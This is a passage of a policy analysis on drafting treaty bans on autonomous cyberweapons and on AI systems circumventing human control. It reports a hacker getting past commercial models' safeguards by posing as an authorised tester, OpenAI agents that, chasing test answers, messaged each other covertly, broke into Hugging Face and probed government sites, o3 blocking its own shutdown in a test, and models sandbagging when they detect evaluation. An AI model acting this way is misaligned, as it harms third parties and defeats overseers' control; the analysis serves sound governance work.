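The organiser's case for arbitrary thresholds is partly sound. Aviation regulators can work with a probability because they can estimate it from decades of accident records and tests of individual parts. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A technical body could still set a figure for something measurable, like the margin in an uplift study, but only if the treaty first specified what to measure and against which baseline. Those choices are political because they decide which companies' products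 stay on the market. If the treaty left them to experts, the same dispute would continue in the technical body. The campaign has become more specific since the exchange, and its cyber example now lists minimum cases. The critic's prediction about the signatories remains untested because no government has yet presented them with a text.

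## Prohibiting autonomous cyberweapons

An autonomous cyberweapon is an AI system that can select and carry out damaging cyberattacks without a human directing each step. A ban on them is harder to write than a ban on nerve agents because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Both search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider do something the owner never intended, and both write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. The most prized vulnerabilities are zero-days, so called because the software's maker doesn't yet know about them and has had zero days to fix them.

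### What counts as an autonomous cyberweapon

A usable definition of an autonomous cyberweapon has to specify the attack's effect, who picks the target, how much of the attack the system runs by itself, whether the system spreads, and whether its operator can still stop it.

The effect specified in the definition should be the disruption, alteration or destruction of computer systems or data without the owner's permission, which would exclude theft of information. Governments spy on one another constantly, international law doesn't clearly forbid it, and no major power would sign a treaty that did. Excluding theft leaves a large gap, because an agent that has entered a power company's network to copy documents may also be able to cut the power, and the company can't tell which it was sent to do until the power is cut.

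Permission separates an attack from authorised security testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems, and from automated patching, in which software repairs flaws with the owner's consent. But a model usually can't check whether permission has been given. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told them he was doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, the OpenAI model flagged one breach of its usage policy and the Anthropic model flagged nine, and he got past these by rewording his requests. A treaty would do better to require someone, such as the company that sells access to the model, to verify permission than to rely on the model to recognise a crime.

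Autonomy is a matter of degree. An attack runs through stages that security specialists call a kill chain: studying the target, getting in, moving to more valuable machines and causing the intended effect. State hackers have automated parts of this for decades while people chose the targets and made the main decisions, so automating one stage can't be the test of autonomy. A better test is how much the human contributed. The hacker in Uren's account often gave only vague instructions, and the agent found the exposed services, wrote the exploits and collected the data. His attacks were close to the boundary and would have crossed it if he had also let the agent choose the victims.

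An autonomous cyberweapon need not spread by itself, but spread largely determines how far the damage goes. NotPetya, which contained no AI, entered Ukrainian companies through accounting software in June 2017 and spread by itself to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. Whoever released it had no practical way to recall it. An agent that chose its own route into each new network could be harder to contain, because defenders stopped NotPetya partly by closing the few routes it could use.

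### The Global Call's cyber clause

The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses no specific red line, but one of its examples would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The campaign lists this example under AI behaviours, although a release is something a developer or operator does. The words "capable of" also make the prohibition depend on what the agent can do. The clause then names three things that the prohibition includes at minimum, but none of them is a release, so it is unclear how they relate to the opening words.

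One element is mass social engineering, accessible to novices, that extracts passwords and other credentials at scale. Social engineering means tricking people, usually by email or phone. This element describes a use of AI and who must be able to carry it out. Researchers could measure the capability with an uplift study in which novices send simulated scam messages to volunteers. But the clause sets no threshold for how much more successful the novices would have to be, and any model that writes a good business letter gives them some help. Microsoft's own safety framework places assistance with low-level phishing at "medium", two levels below "critical". Stolen passwords also don't disrupt a power grid by themselves, so this element doesn't fit well under a heading about critical infrastructure.

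The clause also covers autonomous attacks that run through the full kill chain against hardened critical infrastructure, which come closest to the ordinary idea of an autonomous cyberweapon. Launching such an attack counts as a use, and evaluators can test for the capability to carry one out. They usually do so with a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must take over from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on one such range, called Cooling Tower. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

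Ten attempts are too few for a legal finding. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and a model that fails all ten times could still have a true rate of up to 31%. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and a system that succeeds in only 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 (1 − 0.95^50). A treaty would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as a pass mark. Cyber ranges may also overstate the danger, since many have no defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

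The third element is the discovery and exploitation of zero-days that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This compares how fast a model finds and exploits flaws with how fast others patch them, and the developer controls only the first. An unchanged model could comply one year and breach the clause the next because software companies patched more slowly. Hospitals and factories often install patches months late, so compliance also depends on whose patching counts.

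Public figures on vulnerabilities would be a poor measure of this. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations that were using Mythos Preview to secure their software. The total was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. Some of the rise may have come from defenders looking harder, and the count alone can't show how much. An inspector who relied on it might conclude that flaws were piling up faster than anyone could fix them, even if they weren't.

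One advantage of the element is that if defenders caught up, a release that had been forbidden would become lawful without an amendment to the treaty. But the condition could then be met at some times and not at others, which is hard to reconcile with a prohibition meant to hold in all circumstances.

The campaign doesn't define "uncontrolled", which may be the most important word in the clause. Publishing a model's weights is plainly uncontrolled, because anyone can then run and modify the model, while giving access to a few vetted security teams is plainly controlled. Most commercial releases fall in between, because anyone can pay to use the model but the company filters requests and watches for abuse. The clause would have very different effects depending on whether those releases counted as uncontrolled.

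### How companies define a critical capability

Companies have already tried to define when a model's cyber skills become dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the frameworks that six member companies had in place in January 2026. It finds that they agree on two warning signs: a model that greatly helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack alone. The table summarizes each company's highest threshold.

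| Company | What the model can do | Words left open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "Material uplift" |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "Significantly enhance" |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Sufficient uplift" |
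| Meta | Take over a well-protected corporate network unaided; exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; enable fraud that does widespread economic damage | "Best-practice-protected" |
| Microsoft | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or an expert devise new ways into hardened targets | "Meaningful uplift", "hardened" |
| OpenAI | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and execute a new kind of attack from a general goal | "Many", "hardened" |

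Meta's three thresholds closely resemble the Global Call's three minimum cases, so the campaign's wording is closer to existing industry practice than it first appears. However, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift or which security practices make a target well defended. Companies also use different baselines. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, while Amazon measures it against publicly available research and tools, which could include a rival's model. Most thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers. The forum notes that the frameworks generally contain little about well-resourced state groups, which could do the greatest harm and which a treaty between states would most need to restrain.

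Crossing a threshold rarely requires a company to stop. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards and a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before the outside release of a model that reaches the cyber threshold. It lets Google take into account whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections. That reasoning is fair for a single company, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. A common rule would take away this justification, which is one of the better reasons to have one.

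Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different one in February 2026, and the new policy had reached version 3.4 by July. The wording in the table comes from the older policy.

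OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the rule that comes closest to a prohibition. It requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. The Global Call cites this requirement as evidence that companies have begun to implement red lines. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) described "critical" as the level at which models are unsafe.

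The rule's first real case came eight months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models. The company linked the slowdown both to Astra and to a separate incident in which its AI agents had broken into another firm's systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until it restarted on 28 August.

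Further tests removed the doubt when Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the critical threshold, but that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI made the model generally available two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. When the company tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

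OpenAI appears to have complied with the wording of its framework, which allows work to resume once adequate safeguards exist. The delay was probably expensive. But the company wrote the standard, judged its own compliance, and released the model, so "critical" was a risk threshold, not a red line. A treaty that turned the same definition into an absolute ban would have outlawed a product that the public has been able to use since September. Negotiators would have to decide whether the treaty should ban such products or whether the threshold is in the wrong place.

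### Testing the wordings on four cases

Negotiators could ban a capability, a release, a use, attacks on certain targets, or uncontrolled spread. The table applies a simple version of each ban to four cases.

| Candidate wording | Mythos Preview, given only to defenders | Open-weight model of similar skill | Military agent confined to one network | Self-spreading program that repairs flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
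| No system able to attack hardened targets from start to finish by itself | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if it is that capable |
| No uncontrolled release of such a system | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids if it is that capable |
| No damaging attack without human approval of each main step | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids if the repairs do damage |
| No autonomous attack on hospitals, power grids or nuclear command | Permits | Permits | Depends on whose network it is | Forbids there, if a repair counts as an attack |
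| No program that spreads by itself to computers nobody has approved | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

#### A model reserved for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had autonomously found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that a programme called Project Glasswing limited access to a few major technology companies. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model outperformed earlier ones and improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks.

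A ban on the capability would have stopped Anthropic from building the model, so the companies in the programme could not have used it to find their security flaws. Banning only uncontrolled release would allow the programme and give developers a reason to offer access to defenders first. It would not settle how long access should stay restricted or who decides when to lift the restriction.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, partly to test a suspicion that Anthropic had exaggerated. Its index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on discovering flaws was much less clear. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so extra spending may explain some of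 the extra discoveries. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

A treaty threshold is better set at the ability to build exploits than at the ability to find flaws. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and defenders need that ability most. Building an exploit is closer to carrying out an attack, but it also has defensive uses. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

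The review also showed two problems with writing a test into a treaty annex. Some critics had judged Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for an early version, not the stronger one that the partner companies received. Several benchmarks were also close to saturated, meaning that the best models scored too near the maximum for the test to separate them. If a treaty named one of these benchmarks, its test would soon be useless.

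The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months and shortened the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, although the institute could not say whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. Over two years of negotiation, capabilities would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. The treaty text should therefore describe the forbidden ability in words and leave the choice of tests to a body that can replace them quickly.

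#### A similar model with open weights

A developer that published the weights of a model as skilled as Mythos Preview would commit the clearest breach of a ban on uncontrolled release, because users can remove the safeguards. A ban on damaging attacks would not apply to the developer, only to the people who later misused the model, many of whom would be hard to find.

Uren thinks trying to keep such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2026. It was competitive with two American models, the first released about two months earlier, on structured security tasks, but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.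 Uren concludes that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own systems and private ones.

He is probably right that no rule will keep a given level of skill scarce forever, particularly if some countries with capable developers stay outside the treaty. But a delay can still be valuable, because defenders who get a model six months before everyone else can fix many of the flaws that attackers would have found with it. This supports a timed restriction on release, renewed or lifted as defences improve, rather than a permanent prohibition.

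#### A military agent on one network

Suppose a military sends an agent into one enemy network to disable it. The agent chooses its own route and methods, but it cannot reach other networks and shuts itself down after a day. A ban on release or spread would allow this operation, because the operators have kept the control that matters to outsiders. A rule requiring a human to approve each main step would forbid it, but compliance would be nearly impossible to check from outside because the victim sees the same damage whether or not a human approved the steps.

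The case also shows why a definition of autonomous cyberweapons has to specify what counts as a target. A human chose the network, but the agent chose which machines to attack. The agent therefore falls within the definition if each machine is a target, but may fall outside it if the target is the network. States with cyber forces would almost certainly insist that the network is the target. A reasonable compromise would let a human approve a network once its owner and function are known, and require technical limits that stop the agent from leaving it.

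#### A program that repairs flaws as it spreads

The Welchia worm of 2003 entered Windows computers without their owners' permission, through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster. It removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it also produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks. A more capable AI version might repair thousands of kinds of flaws and still break hospital equipment that depended on the old software.

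A ban that depends on harmful intent would probably permit such a program, and anyone who wrote a worm could claim to be repairing things. A ban on uncontrolled spread would forbid it regardless of intent. Little of value would be lost, because governments can clean up other people's machines under legal authority, working from a list and without releasing anything that spreads by itself. Uren's newsletter mentions that Dutch police removed malware from 14,971 websites during an international operation, and that Canada's intelligence service obtained a court warrant to remove a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, from Canadian systems.

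### Why states hold back

Many governments have military or intelligence units for offensive cyber operations, including US Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Force. These units can disable an air defence radar or a weapons factory without killing anyone, and their commanders would want agents that work faster than people. Under a ban, governments would have to give up an advantage they expect their rivals to keep.

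Defence needs the same technology as attack. EU Cyber Direct's *Governance of disruptive technologies for international peace and security* lists military uses that include detecting intrusions, managing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents automatically. A system that searches a navy's own software for flaws can also search another navy's, and an inspector examining it in a laboratory would struggle to tell the two uses apart. This overlap is the main reason a ban on capability has so little chance, since it would require states to leave their own networks less well defended on the promise that others would do the same.

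Slow attribution adds to the distrust. The British and American governments publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Attackers often route their traffic through hijacked home devices so it appears to come from an ordinary household. An agent that needs few instructions could be even harder to trace because it sends fewer messages back to its operator. Some attackers do make mistakes. The hacker who used Opus and GPT edited his résumé on the compromised server from which he was launching attacks. But states can't rely on such mistakes, and a party that suspected a treaty breach might wait most of a year for proof.

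Governments would also look for exemptions. According to The Future Society's discussion of losing control of AI, experts at the Athens Roundtable expected states and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. A government could easily make the oversight claim for an autonomous cyberweapon by having an officer press a button at the start and then calling the whole operation human-directed.

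For these reasons states have so far preferred voluntary norms. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. *Cyber norms* (2022) recounts that a new expert group and a working group open to every UN member state issued further consensus reports in 2021. Under the norms, among other things, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. They should also report vulnerabilities responsibly, try to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools, and not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

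The norms are a useful starting point for a treaty because rivals, including the United States, Russia and China, have accepted the wording. But the norm on critical infrastructure covers only activity that violates a state's existing obligations under international law, and in wartime a power station that supplies an army base may be a lawful target. The norm also refers to intentional damage, so if an autonomous agent exceeds its instructions and shuts down a hospital, the state that launched it can say it did not intend to. A treaty on autonomous systems would need to make a state answerable for launching an agent without adequate limits, even if it did not intend the harm.

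*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber discussions, focusing on convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. These aims are more modest than a ban, and they fit what states have been willing to accept. Confidence-building measures such as a hotline between cyber commands could still help with autonomous agents. If an agent escaped into a third country, a quick and credible warning from its operator might prevent further damage and retaliation.

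### Bans by target and bans on spread

A ban limited to certain targets leaves military cyber forces most of their freedom. Hospitals are the easiest targets to include, since the laws of war already protect them and hardly any government would defend an attack on one. Power grids are more contentious because armies use electricity too. Nuclear command systems deserve protection because an intrusion by an autonomous agent could look like preparation for a first strike, and the state under attack would have very little time to find out whether anyone had ordered it.

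An agent can avoid protected systems only if it can recognise them, which is difficult in practice. Hospitals rent space on commercial cloud servers that also hold the data of factories and ministries. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem to mark protected medical systems, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. The emblem would help law-abiding agents avoid hospitals, but it would also show criminal gangs where they are. Nuclear powers won't publish a list of their command systems, so a ban could protect those systems only indirectly, by forbidding autonomous attacks on any military network whose function the attacker doesn't know.

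Participants in Athens discussed protecting infrastructure by forbidding advanced models from taking autonomous control of energy, water and finance. AI could recommend actions, but a human would have to carry them out. This would reduce the damage from a hijacked model inside a power company, but it would not stop an agent attacking from outside. Participants also noted that some governments would reject the rule on the grounds that it would slow their economies.

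A ban on uncontrolled spread has the best prospects. States have a selfish reason to accept it, since a program that spreads by itself can return to the country that released it. NotPetya, for example, disrupted Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. A violation would also leave copies of the program with its victims. Security firms around the world could collect these and show that the program spreads, without inspecting laboratories or measuring a model's skill. They would still need to find out who released it, which could take months, but they wouldn't have to argue about whether the ban had been broken.

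The wording could be short:

1. No State Party shall release a program that enters computers without authorisation and spreads by itself to computers that no human has approved as targets. Each State Party shall prohibit and prevent such a release by any person under its jurisdiction.
2. A program used in a military or law enforcement operation shall have technical limits on where it can run and for how long, and a tested means of stopping it.

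The wording deliberately does not mention AI. If the ban covered only AI systems, a government accused of releasing a worm could reply that it was ordinary software, as NotPetya was, and the two sides would then argue about what counts as AI. The second paragraph is much harder to check than the first, because outsiders would see the limits only after capturing the program, and a state could claim to have added them when it had not.

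Neither paragraph would stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model that could write such a program for anyone who asked. Preventing that would require a separate rule on release, with a capability threshold, independent tests and probably a time limit. This rule would be harder to negotiate because it would restrain companies that have done nothing wrong yet.

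## Prohibiting the circumvention of human control

An AI system circumvents human control when it acts to stop authorised people from monitoring, restricting, correcting or shutting it down. A system can escape human control without anyone wanting it to, whereas someone has to want the damage an autonomous cyberweapon does. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers while trying to do well on tests.

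### Five prohibitions with one name

Calls to ban "loss of control" cover at least five separate prohibitions. The best known is the termination principle. The Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement of principles, oblige an institution to shut down an AI system that humans can no longer control. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the guidelines, but its own example would ban developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". A developer breaks the 2018 rule if it keeps running a system after humans lose control of it. It can break the Global Call's rule just by building a system that couldn't be shut down in that situation, which may be long before any loss of control. A treaty needs both rules, because being able to shut a system down doesn't help if nobody is required to do it.

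The campaign puts self-replication and self-improvement into a single clause, which covers systems "capable of" either without explicit human authorisation. Capability is a poor test because whether a model can copy itself depends largely on whether it can reach the file that holds its weights and a computer to run them on. The same model may be capable in one company's network and not in another's. The IDAIS statement from Beijing is stricter, since it calls for human "approval and assistance" and counts the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability as replication or improvement. The two acts should have separate clauses because improvement, unlike copying, is gradual.

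The Beijing statement addresses evasion of monitoring with a ban on systems that "consistently" cause their designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able the systems are to cross the other red lines. A system that deceived its developer only once might comply, even if the deception concerned something serious. Experts at the Athens Roundtable discussed a narrower ban on hidden communication between AI systems.

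None of these lists separately prohibits people from deliberately removing the controls, as when an engineer switches off monitoring to finish a test sooner. Such a prohibition would be the easiest of the five to enforce, because there is a person to question. It would need an exception for safety testing, since evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards on purpose to find out what the model can do.

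| Prohibition | Who bears the duty | Forbidden act or result | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable systems | Developer and operator | Building a system that its operator cannot stop, or failing to stop one after losing control | Shutdown drills; time between warning and shutdown |
| Unauthorised self-replication | Whoever holds the weights | A copy in a place that no authorised person approved | List of approved copies; records of access to the weights |
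| Unauthorised self-improvement | Developer | An AI system making itself or a successor more capable without human approval | Training and approval records; capability tests before and after |
| Evasion of monitoring | Developer and operator | Running a system that hides its actions or gets round restrictions | Logs that the system cannot alter |
| Removal of controls by a person | That person and their employer | Disabling monitoring, limits or shutdown without authority | Access records; testimony |

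### From the AI system to its developer

The obvious wording, "no AI system shall escape human control", fails because a treaty binds states. An AI system can't consent to a treaty or pay a fine. The state has to promise something about its own conduct and about the rules it will impose on developers, and drafters can frame that promise as a duty of result, of conduct or of proof. (Whether an agent's acts can count as the acts of a state is a separate matter of state responsibility.)

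Under a duty of result, any escape is a breach. Victims can easily prove it using their own records that an agent got in, and a developer can't defend itself by producing a safety manual. But no developer can currently guarantee that its agents won't escape. The UN scientific panel's first report, quoted by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Even a careful state would therefore eventually breach the treaty. Britain would already have done so, given the nineteen unsanctioned actions that its AI Security Institute counted during tests. A strict duty of result also gives developers a reason to hide any escapes they discover.

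A duty of conduct requires developers to take prescribed precautions, such as isolating test systems from the internet and reviewing logs. The developer knows in advance what it has to do, and an inspector can check whether it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers lack incentives to adopt them. This is good reason to think that requiring precautions would help. But a developer can follow every instruction on an outdated list while its agents get out by a route the list doesn't mention.

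The Beijing statement puts the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and mentions rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as possible ways to do so. Medicines regulators apply the same principle, so a company can't sell a drug just because nobody has shown it to be harmful. For AI agents, uncertainty would count against the developer, which would give developers a strong commercial reason to invest in better evidence. However, nobody can yet supply a mathematical proof of good behaviour for a frontier model, so in practice developers would have to rely on tests.

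### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The best-documented incident is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of it. In May, agents in training began to leave one another messages on an internal server and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, but its leaders did not understand what the messages meant. They repaired the server and testing resumed.

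The agents were working on a hard cybersecurity test and looked elsewhere for the answers. From 10 July they targeted Hugging Face, where they got into dozens of servers and obtained some private data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* stresses that no human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says Hugging Face reported it to the police before knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked its models to the attack on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

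Other cases then came to light, several of them older. In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the story came out. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

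On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the agents read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and took data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, access to non-public information or changes to SEC systems. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, call the access unauthorised but add that, according to the agencies, it exposed no private data.

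Accounts differ on who discovered the intrusions. Huamani and Burke write that OpenAI found them during its own review, and that the research lab Transluce gave it further details about agents it had already identified. Görgen credits Transluce with the discovery and writes that OpenAI had missed the intrusions. The activity took place over the summer, and the public heard of it in late September.

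Transluce also found a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the attempt to 17 June, when agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests. The agents were apparently looking up school statistics to answer an ordinary research question. The researchers told the department about the attempt on 25 September, and the department found no effect on its systems. They also found an attempt to hack Canada's national archive, which they do not confidently attribute to OpenAI.

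The Australian case took almost as long. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox.

### Which wordings the agents breached

The table applies six possible wordings to four of these incidents.

| Wording | Hugging Face | German wiki | SEC and Census Bureau | Department of Education |
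|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result: no AI system enters a computer without permission | Breached | Unclear, since a wiki invites edits | Unclear, since the data were public | Not breached, since the attempt failed |
| No evasion of monitoring or restrictions | Breached | Breached | Not shown | Not shown |
| No system that its operator cannot stop | Not breached once OpenAI knew | Not breached once OpenAI knew | Not shown | Not shown |
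| No unauthorised self-replication | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Conduct: watch for warning signs and act on them | Breached | Breached, if acting includes telling outsiders | Breached, if developers must review their agents' internet use | Same as for the SEC |
| Proof of safety before release | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row is the most surprising because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's wider review as covering internet use during training and evaluation. A rule of "no release until safety is shown" would therefore not have applied to the most serious loss-of-control incident so far. A duty to prove safety has to begin earlier, when a developer first gives a capable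 model the means to act on other computers.

Developers can't prove that a model is safe to test before they have tested it. At that stage, they should instead have to prove that the test environment is sealed, that someone is watching, and that the operator can stop everything quickly. An engineer can demonstrate these things without knowing how the model will behave.

The SEC case shows why "escape" and "unauthorised access" need definitions. Most of the activity OpenAI has reviewed was routine research on public web pages. Some agents went beyond this and, according to Transluce, sometimes broke sites' explicit usage policies. If breaking a website's terms of use violated a treaty, ordinary web-scraping companies would put states in breach every day. If only the theft of private data counted, the attempt on the Department of Education would be lawful because it failed. A better wording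 would cover any attempt to defeat a technical barrier, successful or not, and leave terms of use to national law.

The duty of conduct does best in the comparison, though its value depends on which precautions it lists. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had a warning in late May that didn't reach the people who needed it. Görgen cites a New York Times report that employees had warned management months earlier about inadequate monitoring during tests, and that managers answered that testing had to keep to the release schedule. An inspector could establish both facts from emails and interviews. OpenAI later identified a cause that would have been harder to legislate for. Agents that had no acceptable way to give up kept trying more drastic things. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during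 the breach. Letting the agents give up would have been an easy precaution, but it's doubtful that a treaty annex written in 2025 would have included it.

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. In its brief, the UN panel treats it partly as a lapse in basic cybersecurity, but is more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and neglects well-tested rules of corporate liability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

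A treaty can assign the duty without settling this dispute. OpenAI built the models, chose the tests and ran the network, so the duty falls on the developer on either view. The dispute matters more for how long a list of precautions will work. A good list should last for years if the trouble was poor security, but it will need constant revision if agents can learn to understand safeguards and plan around them, as the panel fears. Görgen mentions that OpenAI admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards. One incident isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the treaty body should be able to change the list without reopening the treaty.

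### What tests can and cannot show

The value of a duty of proof depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Casper and Mindermann describe the auditing of AI systems as a developing but immature field. Nearly every developer now evaluates its models, but with widely varying rigour. Laboratory results are poor predictors of how a model will behave in real use and of the worst it might do. They also depend on the tools and settings that evaluators give the model.

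The gravest concern in the report, which the Athens experts had also raised, is evaluation awareness, meaning that some models can tell when they are being tested. Such a model may deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous skill. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight. The contributors list "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority. Leading scientists therefore think the red lines that negotiators would be asking for don't exist yet.

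Rare behaviour is also hard to detect, even if a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Suppose an agent tries to get round its restrictions once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999^1000). If customers then give the agent a million tasks, it will make about 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need roughly 30,000 tests with no attempts, and all of them would have to resemble real use.

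A failed test is more informative than a pass, because a model that evades its monitors in an evaluation has shown that it can. A treaty can therefore treat a failure as grounds for restrictions, but should treat a pass only as permission to continue under supervision.

### Three hard cases

#### A model that resists shutdown only in a test

Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes a 2025 stress test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down. The test harmed nobody, and the researchers remained in charge throughout.

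Under a ban on systems that resist shutdown, a developer whose own test revealed such resistance would be breaking the law, while a rival with the same kind of model that never ran the test would appear compliant. This would give developers a strong reason not to test, which is the main reason to avoid defining a prohibition by behaviour alone. A duty of result would be too lenient, because a failed attempt in the laboratory would not count as a breach, even though the next attempt might occur outside it.

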